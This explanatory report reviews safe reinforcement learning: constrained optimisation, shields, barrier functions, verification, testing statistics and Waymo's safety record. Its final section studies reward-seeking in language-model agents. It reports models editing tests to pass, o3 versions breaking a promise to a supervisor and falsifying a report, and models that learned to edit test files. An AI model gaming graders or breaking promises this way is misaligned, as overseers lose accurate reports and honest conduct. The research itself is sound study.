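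Real training changes the policy more gradually, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle of violations and excessive caution, which occurs because the multiplier adjusts late. Its remedy is to add a penalty on the square of the excess over the limit, which takes effect at once. With a weight of 50 on that term and λ = 9, the best policy for the robot takes the short route 60% of the time and falls on 6% of runs. Without the term, the best policy would always take the short route and fall on 10% of runs.

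Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. At each update it predicts how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the largest predicted gain in reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within the limit and the policy stays within a trust region of size δ. The predictions use the states that the old policy visited, so the new policy's true cost can be higher. Achiam and colleagues prove that it exceeds the limit by at most

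√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, caused by the new policy's choice of action. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an excess of 14. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound of 140 at ε = 0.1 rules out nothing. The paper also derives an update that guarantees compliance, but its steps may be too small to be practical.

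*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that CPO broke the cost limit in all four test tasks because of approximation errors, although Kushwaha and colleagues credit CPO with keeping training safe. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by live interaction under a limit on average cost, and credit only one, DOPE, with a guarantee of safety during training.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, changed the trust region so that in theory it contains only safe policies. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, uses a measure of distance between policies that grows to infinity as a policy's cost approaches the limit d. In practice the algorithm has to estimate the cost, so a policy can still exceed the limit. C-TRPO then ignores the reward and only reduces the cost until it is down to 80% of the limit.

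They compared ten algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs of 10 million steps each. Besides the final cost, they added up the amount by which each policy exceeded the limit throughout training. These are the results for one locomotion task and one navigation task:

| Algorithm | Locomotion: reward | Locomotion: total violations | Navigation: reward | Navigation: final cost | Navigation: total violations |
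|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian with a trust region | 5,327 | 1,110 | 34.6 | 20.6 | 4,890 |
| CPO | 5,570 | 117 | 29.8 | 23.1 | 2,247 |
| C-TRPO | 5,513 | 186 | 30.3 | 21.7 | 1,466 |
| P3O (fixed penalty weight) | 5,492 | 0 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 1,368 |

In the navigation task, the Lagrangian method's final policy had a lower cost than CPO's or C-TRPO's, but the method accumulated more than twice as many violations during training. Someone who tested only the final policies would have ranked it the safest of the three. P3O had the fewest violations but made hardly any progress in navigation. Across all eight tasks, methods based on multipliers generally achieved high rewards but committed many violations during training.

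*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Feng, 2025) attributes constraint violations to algorithms that maximise the gain in reward at every update, which leaves no margin for errors in the estimated cost. Feng's method becomes more cautious when a violation is likely, and it reduced violations by up to 99%. A cost limit of zero is harder to meet, and according to *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025), existing methods often either keep violating it or become too cautious to do the task. At each update, the SB-TRPO algorithm aims for a fixed fraction of the best available cost reduction and uses the rest of the step to increase reward.

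In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) move towards the safe set over several rounds instead of trying to reach it in one step. Each round calculates somewhat safer action probabilities, without the restrictions that a network imposes, and then trains the network to imitate them. They prove that these rounds converge to the safe set, and report results as good as or better than those of highly tuned alternatives. The robot can still violate the safety limit before the rounds converge. If the limit were falls on 5% of runs and each round halved the excess, a robot that began by falling on 10% of runs would still fall on 7.5% after one round and 6.25% after two.

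None of this protects a machine from a single bad action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter and recommends separate safeguards for physical systems.

### Shields built from a formal model

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that fail the check. The check has to cover whether the machine can stay safe afterwards, as well as whether the next state is safe. Suppose a robot is moving towards a staircase and, before each move, can change its speed by at most one cell per step. From a speed of 4, it needs 6 cells to stop, because it moves 3 cells, then 2, then 1. If it is only 5 cells from the edge, it hasn't fallen yet but can no longer avoid falling. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) accordingly separates the safe set, where a machine meets its limits now,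 from the feasible set, where it will keep meeting them under its policy.

A designer can use elimination to compute the states from which safety is still possible. The calculation starts with every state in which nothing bad has happened. It removes each state where every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining state, and the shield permits only such actions. If the robot is 9 cells from the stairs at speed 3, the shield stops it from accelerating, because it would then be 5 cells away at speed 4, too close to stop in time. It may keep its speed, because it would then be 6 cells away and need only 3 to stop.

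The designer can write the safety rule in temporal logic, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, and doesn't need exact probabilities. But the model has to include every possible outcome. If a wet floor delays braking by one step, stopping from speed 4 takes 10 cells instead of 6, and a shield built for a dry floor acts too late. The shield also needs accurate information about the state. If the sensor reads 10 cells when the distance is 9, the shield lets the robot accelerate and the robot falls. A designer can subtract the largest possible sensor error from every reading if the error has a known maximum.

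As long as these assumptions hold and the robot starts inside the computed set, it always has a safe action available. If the robot ends up outside the set, the shield has no action to permit, so the designer has to add an emergency rule, such as braking as hard as possible, which is not guaranteed to work. The calculation also visits every state, so for a large system the designer has to group states and treat each group as cautiously as its most dangerous member.

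Kushwaha and colleagues add that a badly designed shield can make the policy too cautious by keeping it from experiencing parts of the state space. For the same reason, a policy trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it.

### Barrier functions

Engineers who control machines with continuous positions and speeds often use a control barrier function instead of a list of states. This is a function h(x) that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter permits an action only if the next state x′ satisfies

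h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The margin can then shrink by at most a fraction η per step, so if it starts positive it never becomes negative. When the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter picks the nearest one that satisfies it.

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and η is 0.1. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. If the policy outputs a speed of 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, the filter reduces it to 2 metres per second.

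This version assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so a valid barrier has to subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 8 metres, and a barrier calculated for the stronger braking lets it get up to 4 metres too close. Errors in measured distance or speed can also leave it too little room to stop.

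The condition can also become impossible to satisfy, for example when a car has to brake for an obstacle and another vehicle is close behind. Engineers often program the filter to accept the smallest possible violation when this happens. This keeps the machine under control but no longer guarantees safety.

A related filter, which Kushwaha and colleagues attribute to Dalal and colleagues, predicts the effect of each action and adjusts the action as little as possible to keep the next state within bounds. With this filter, the agent violated no constraints during training on the tasks tested. The filter can use a learned model, but its protection then depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

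### Handing over to a simpler controller

Another arrangement, the Simplex architecture, lets the trained policy control the machine until a monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The simpler controller doesn't need to do the task well, and may only have to stop the machine. SOOPER switches to its cautious policy on the same principle, but uses learned estimates of the danger.

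The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. For the robot that needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, a monitor that checks every half second has to switch to the simple controller when 6 metres remain, because the robot may travel 2 metres between checks. Predictive safety filters replace this fixed threshold with a search, before each action, for a plan that starts with the proposed action and ends in a safe state. If the filter finds such a plan, it stores the plan and allows the action. If not, the machine follows the rest of the last stored plan. The machine always has a plan to follow if the model is accurate and there is a safe plan at the start.

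Verifying the simple controller depends on a model of the machine and its brakes, as with a barrier function. Both controllers may also rely on the same sensors, so if the camera misses a pedestrian, the simple controller doesn't take over. The designer also needs a safe state to aim for. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and a drone has to land before it can shut down.

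Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to maximise reward in states where it can stay safe, and to minimise a measure of how far it is from safety in states where it cannot. They report no safety violations on tasks with few state variables, and fewer than existing methods on tasks with more.

### Can engineers verify the network itself?

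Verification tries to prove that a network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a given range. Testing can't do this, because the range contains too many inputs to try. In a common type of network, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network is linear for any fixed choice of which units are at zero. A verifier can therefore split the problem into linear cases, but a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them. Practical tools calculate bounds on each unit's output to rule out most cases without examining them.

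In a well-known early success in 2017, the verifier Reluplex proved, for example, that networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu would not give unnecessary warnings in certain situations. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units, or about 13,000 parameters, and approximates part of a table computed by dynamic programming. The Tartu driving policies are more than 40 times as large.

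Proving something about a single output is also easier than proving that a machine stays safe over time. To prove safety over time, a verifier starts with a range of states, bounds the network's possible actions and then the possible next states, and repeats. Each bound includes some states that the machine can't reach, and these errors accumulate until the range covers unsafe states even if the policy is safe. A standard benchmark for such tools is a quadcopter with 12 state variables and a controller with 192 hidden units. Newer tools can handle much larger networks when they only check whether small changes to one input alter the output.

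Even a complete proof applies only to the property someone has written down. Engineers can specify "closer than 2 metres" for a policy that receives exact positions, but nobody can define the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian. It is therefore often more practical to verify only a small shield or fallback controller and leave the large network unverified.

### Waymo's onboard check

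Waymo's taxis have an on-board system that checks each planned path, separate from the one that proposes it. According to Waymo, this validation layer tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers this separate check essential because a single network that turns images into steering commands is hard to understand when it fails.

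But the layer is itself "AI-based" and draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. It is therefore not a shield in the formal sense, which gets its guarantee from an explicit model. A learned checker can judge situations that no one has managed to write rules for, but it can also make unforeseen mistakes. Waymo's description gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or misses a dangerous path, and leaves out what the car does if the layer rejects every proposal.

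A run-time checker gives less protection if it tends to fail in the same situations as the system it checks. Suppose a driving system proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 hours. If the checker fails independently and misses 1% of these paths, one gets through every million hours. If half of the paths come from a perception error that both systems share, the checker misses that half, and one gets through about every 20,000 hours.

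### What remains when conditions change?

Safety constraints and run-time checks both depend on conditions that can change after deployment. On the waxed floor, the short route carries a 30% risk of a fall, so a robot that takes it half the time falls on 15% of runs, three times the 5% limit. The robot's multiplier can't correct this unless training continues, and a shield that still uses the old model won't detect the higher risk.

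*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods meant to stay safe while they adapt. Tomashevskiy credits only two of the 11 methods in the main comparison with hard guarantees. The others allow safety violations within a budget, or limit them only on average or with some probability. Most of the methods also assume that the environment or the policy's performance changes smoothly, which excludes sudden changes such as a newly waxed floor.

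The two exceptions need a lot of advance knowledge. One, a shield for partially observed problems, tracks every state the machine could be in and follows a given specification of what to reach and what to avoid. The other masks any action that leads towards an unsafe state, and needs a list of unsafe states for each task. Tomashevskiy considers it unrealistic to know the unsafe states for all future tasks. The survey's table lists both guarantees as probabilistic, so a "hard" guarantee here applies to each state but does not rule out violations.

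The simplest strategy is to stay in situations that the change hasn't affected. This can preserve the original guarantee, but it fails if the change affects every situation, as even a slow drift may eventually do. The safety rule can also go out of date. In Tomashevskiy's example, a limit of 40 miles per hour that suited a car's test area could be dangerously low on a motorway and much too high off-road.

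*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most safety filters react only once the policy has proposed something unsafe. By then the machine may not have time to adapt. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, proposes a layer called LILAC+ that tries to act earlier. It forecasts how conditions will change, compares how fast the policy would have to adapt with how fast it can, and tightens the limits if adaptation looks too slow. It also converts the remaining cost budget into limits on the next few actions. In a simulated motorway merge, it had fewer violations than fixed limits and earned a competitive reward, including in conditions it had not encountered before. Its protection depends on recognising the new conditions correctly and on a safe action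 still being available.

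## How can anyone tell before deployment that a policy is safe enough?

Safety constraints and run-time checks work only under certain assumptions, so someone still has to test the finished system. The simplest test is to run the policy many times and count the failures. If failures are rare, this takes an impractical number of runs.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the delivery robot has completed n test runs without a fall. If its true risk of a fall is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any risk that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest risk that remains possible:

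p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. After 100 clean runs, the risk could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the robot falls once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 runs, and if it falls twice, to about 6,300.

A robot has to be much safer than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its risk of falling is 1 in 2,000 per run, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a fall. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Repeated testing, by contrast, makes it easier to pass by luck. If a company tests 20 versions that each have a risk of 1 in 1,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

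The runs also have to resemble the robot's future work, so 3,000 trips on a dry floor reveal nothing about a waxed one.

### Road deaths and software updates

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this formula to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

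Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before cars go on sale. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because showing that a death rate is half as high takes twice as many miles.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that deploying driverless cars early could speed up their improvement and save more lives overall than waiting for certainty, but that a crash by an unready car could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

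The formula assumes that the policy stays the same throughout the test. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said Waymo's taxis were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a software version used for ten weeks covers 20 million miles. Even if nobody dies, those miles alone show only that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

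Evidence from earlier versions still counts if an update changes little. Suppose the delivery robot completes 3,000 clean runs, and its new software would act differently on 1% of runs. On the other 99%, both versions do the same thing, so the new risk is at most the old risk plus 1 percentage point. The limit the tester can prove rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, because every run that differs might end in a fall. To prove a lower limit, the tester has to find out what happens on those runs.

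### Estimating a new policy from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from recordings of an old one. The basic method gives each recorded run a weight. If μ is the old policy and π the new one, a run of H steps has the weight

w = π(a₀|s₀)/μ(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_{H−1}|s_{H−1})/μ(a_{H−1}|s_{H−1})

A run's weight is how many times as likely the run is under the new policy as under the old one. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know them. Multiplying each run's return by its weight and averaging the results gives the right answer on average, provided that the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

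Suppose the old policy took the short route half the time and the new one would take it 10% of the time. Short trips then have a weight of 0.2 and long trips 1.8. With a fall penalty of 50 and no discounting, the short route is worth 3 and the long route 7. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 7 = 6.6, which is what the new policy would earn on average.

The trouble starts when a run contains many such choices. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64 for one choice and 1.64ᴴ for H choices. Dividing the number of recordings by this figure shows roughly how many runs of the new policy would be equally informative. The table does this for 10,000 recordings of an old policy that chooses between two actions at random:

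| Choices per run | New policy prefers one action 60% of the time | New policy prefers one action 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,615 | 6,098 |
| 10 | 6,756 | 71 |
| 20 | 4,564 | fewer than 1 |
| 50 | 1,407 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 198 | fewer than 1 |

With 20 choices, the second policy would take its preferred action every time in 12% of runs. The old policy does so in about one run in a million, so each such run gets a weight of about 127,000. A set of 10,000 recordings probably contains no such run, but if it contains one, that run largely determines the estimate.

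Capping the largest weights reduces the noise but biases the result. One can also learn the new policy's value function from the recordings, but its estimates may be wrong for actions that are rare in the recordings. "Doubly robust" methods start from the learned values and use the weights to correct their errors. The result is right on average if either the weights or the learned values are correct.

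Weighting has a more basic flaw when accidents are rare, because if the recordings contain no accidents, the weighted estimate of the accident rate is zero for every new policy, however dangerous.

### Why distance from a recorded path misleads

An open-loop test replays a recorded drive and compares the policy's plan with what the human driver did. The usual measure is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by a research group that helps to run the NAVSIM and AlpaSim benchmarks, gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. The recorded car drives at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h, and another keeps the same speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road:

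| Plan | Average distance from the recorded path | Simplified NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 70 km/h | 18.75 m | 0.70 |
| Swerve off the road | 0.90 m | 0.00 |

The slower car falls behind by 8.3 metres every second, so the harmless choice to drive slower puts it far behind within a few seconds. A car can leave the road by moving less than two metres, so the swerve looks about 20 times better when judged by distance.

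NAVSIM corrects this by simulating the plan for a few seconds and scoring safety, comfort and progress. But the car doesn't replan during those seconds, so the test can't show whether the policy would recover from a mistake or make a worse one. A later version adds images rendered in advance from other positions, headings and speeds, and gives more weight to the situations the policy is likely to reach.

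AlpaSim runs a closed-loop test, in which each action moves the simulated car and the policy receives new images from the car's new position. The organisers' 2026 challenge uses thousands of secret scenes from ten countries, so developers can't tune their policies to the test. Policies also have limited memory and are expected to produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, whereas on NAVSIM a policy could score well despite being too slow for a real car. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a half-second planning delay.

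A closed-loop test is only as reliable as its simulation of other road users. For example, testing a self-play policy only among its own copies could miss crashes it would cause among other drivers.

### Searching for rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, testers can start each run in a rare situation instead of waiting for it to arise. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 km, and the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. That is one collision in 10 million km, so testers would have to simulate about 30 million km of ordinary driving for a 95% chance of seeing one. If every run starts just before the pedestrian steps out, 300 runs give the same chance. Testers can then multiply the collision rate in these runs by the real frequency of the situation to estimate how many such collisions would occur per kilometre.

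This only works for situations that someone has thought of, and it needs a good estimate of how common they are. When either is missing, testers can estimate the risk in stages. They simulate 1,000 random runs and keep the 10% that come closest to a collision. They then restart 1,000 copies from the most dangerous moments of those runs, with new random events, and again keep the closest 10%. If they repeat this until the fifth round and the runs kept there all end in collisions, the estimated risk is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, from only 5,000 simulations.

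Testers can also train an adversary to cause failures, as researchers did against KataGo. An adversary can find faults that nobody expected, but the number it finds doesn't show how often they would occur in traffic. It may also find unavoidable accidents, such as a pedestrian running into the side of the car, so testers usually penalise it for unlikely behaviour. Failures may still exist even if the adversary finds none, because its search, unlike formal verification, doesn't cover every case.

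Real accidents are another source of difficult situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results are relevant to the risk of death, for which road data are scarce, but the method can only test situations in which people crashed, and software may fail in situations that people find easy.

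### Does the simulator match reality?

Testers can check a simulator by recreating real runs in simulation and comparing the results. Suppose the delivery robot fails in 2% of a large set of simulated runs. In 200 real runs it fails 10 times, or 5%, but in the simulated versions of those runs it fails only 6 times, or 3%. The simulator seems to understate the risk by 2 percentage points. Adding this to the original 2% gives a corrected estimate of 4%, though the correction is uncertain with only 200 real runs.

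If the robot fails once in a million runs, 200 real runs will almost certainly contain no failures. Testers then have to compare the simulator with real runs on more common events, such as hard braking or narrow gaps, and assume that a simulator that gets these right also gets accidents right. That assumption can be wrong if accidents have different causes, such as a sensor fault that the simulator leaves out. KE:SAI plans to use a research car to study sensor noise and calibration for this reason.

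A simulator that matches real driving in ordinary conditions may also fail to match it under a new policy. If the policy has learned to exploit errors in its training simulator, testing it in the same simulator will overstate its performance. Testing in an independently built simulator makes this less likely, although both simulators may leave out the same things.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis now provide far more evidence than any test fleet. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers. The count is small, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, 8.8, is far below 58.

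The comparison counts all such crashes, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, excluding motorways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injuries of any severity, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers including Kusano and Scanlon.

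The comparison with human drivers is still imperfect because Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, its cities have little snow, and the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. The figures also combine every software version, so they can't show whether the latest one is better or worse. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a single unchanging system with no deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

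The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers went through the crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept those that a person would normally report to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. The table sets the result beside Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury:

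| Area | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: crashes people would report, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |

The two columns cover different crashes over different periods, so their figures need not match. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an overall reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on Waymo's own analysis, though the size of the benefit in a particular city is much less certain.

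IIHS mainly criticises the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC wants data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently.

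Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria before deployment and setting out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It doesn't use the crash comparison for this decision, but the crash record later serves as a check on the process.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while children were getting on or off. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

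In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus, and prioritised moving out of the way over staying still. An update to one part of the system had made an existing feature dangerous, so miles driven with earlier software were weak evidence about the new release.

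Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, and that it refused a request from Austin's school district to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

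The district had recorded 19 violations. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer complaining that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The installation was still under way on that date, so some of those five cars may not have had the new software. But The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three violations after 17 November, when every car had it.

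*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account of a case on 12 January 2026 that had a different immediate cause. By that account, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Testing the driving policy alone would not have exposed this failure, because the error came from a person the system relied on.

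In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. The correction may still have had an effect, because the period since has been much longer than the roughly two months before it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

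The public documents do not attribute any of these errors to reinforcement learning. The recall report describes a change in prediction and a wrong priority. Either could occur in learned or hand-written software.

The 12 cited violations don't appear in Waymo's crash figures because none led to a crash. Even a much worse fault could be hard to see there. Suppose, for illustration, that a taxi meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, always drives past it, and seriously injures a child on one pass in 1,000. Waymo's rate of serious crashes would rise from 0.01 to 0.11 per million miles, which is still about half the human rate of 0.21.

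The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would reveal such a fault long before the crash rate did. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate it, because the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing, and Waymo publishes its mileage but not how often its cars encounter stopped buses.

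## Do the same limits appear in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

The systems discussed so far choose movements, moves in a game or matches between drivers and passengers. A language-model agent, such as a program that repairs software or fills in web forms, chooses text. Some of this text is for people to read, and some is tool calls, which are commands to run code, open a file or load a web page. Each call can change what the agent can do next, so the agent also faces a sequential decision problem.

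### How a language model fits the framework

The agent's observation is its context, which contains its instructions, its earlier output and the results of its tool calls. Its action is the next piece of text. If the model only writes, the next context is the old one with the new text added. If it calls a tool, the result also depends on files, servers and people that the context describes only in part, so the problem is a POMDP. A belief state is calculated from the history, which the context records, but the software around the model may have to shorten the context in a long task.

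The reward usually comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the result, such as a set of software tests or another language model. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to repair a program and four pass the tests, two by fixing the program and two by editing the tests. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, uses the average score of the 16 attempts, here 0.25, as the baseline. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 before any rescaling, so training reinforces the two cheats as strongly as the two repairs.

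The framework also fits less well because a language model has learned a great deal before it receives any rewards, whereas the delivery robot learned its policy from rewards alone. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes training first on web text, then on higher-quality text and worked reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning across about a million environments. An agent's bad behaviour can therefore come from its training text, its reinforcement learning or its instructions.

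Reinforcement learning now often takes more computation than the first stage of training, on text. Lambert gives the example of Beam, a model whose first stage used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for just under four weeks. Its reinforcement learning used 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks, at least 1.7 times as much chip time, and included more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

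A model can score well by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking resembles the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, where running to the end of the level earned the same reward as reaching the coin, but it is harder to train away. Moving the coin separates the two goals in CoinRun, whereas a reward-seeking model changes its aim whenever the grader changes, and still gets full reward if it predicts the grader correctly.

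In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure this tendency by changing what a model learns about its grader. They generate thousands of articles, memos and style guides about a fictional world in which, for example, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. One copy of the model trains on these documents, and a second trains on a version with the two preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the style rewarded in its documents in 70% of its programs, and the second uses that same style in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, so they contain no example of a model obeying the grader for either copy to imitate.

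The method has to make two parties' wishes conflict because a model may otherwise infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, the researchers gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents saying that EU law favoured a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. The researchers then tried the full method on three models, each trained to please either the grader, users or the leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

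Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions were more inclined to follow the grader over users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the later versions are unlikely to have just been better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

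They also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
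|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it trained on any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Training on documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty made it far more honest, even though they described the leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

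Training that rewards cheating had a larger effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the test files. In one style comparison, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15.

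These changes were measured, but the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The late version of o3 was also an intermediate one without safety training, so its 87% result is weak evidence of how often a released model would break a promise. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise the documents and the training method many times to get reliable results. A model that shows no gap may not have recalled the documents.

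### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training on many tasks reinforces a strategy that works on all of them more often than a trick that works on only one. Suppose that, on any given task, a model is at first 10,000 times as likely to use a trick specific to that task as to reason about the grader. Training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. With a single task, both strategies double in weight 20 times, so the trick stays 10,000 times as likely. With ten tasks and two rounds on each, each trick doubles only twice, but reasoning about the grader still doubles 20 times and becomes about 26 times as likely as the trick.

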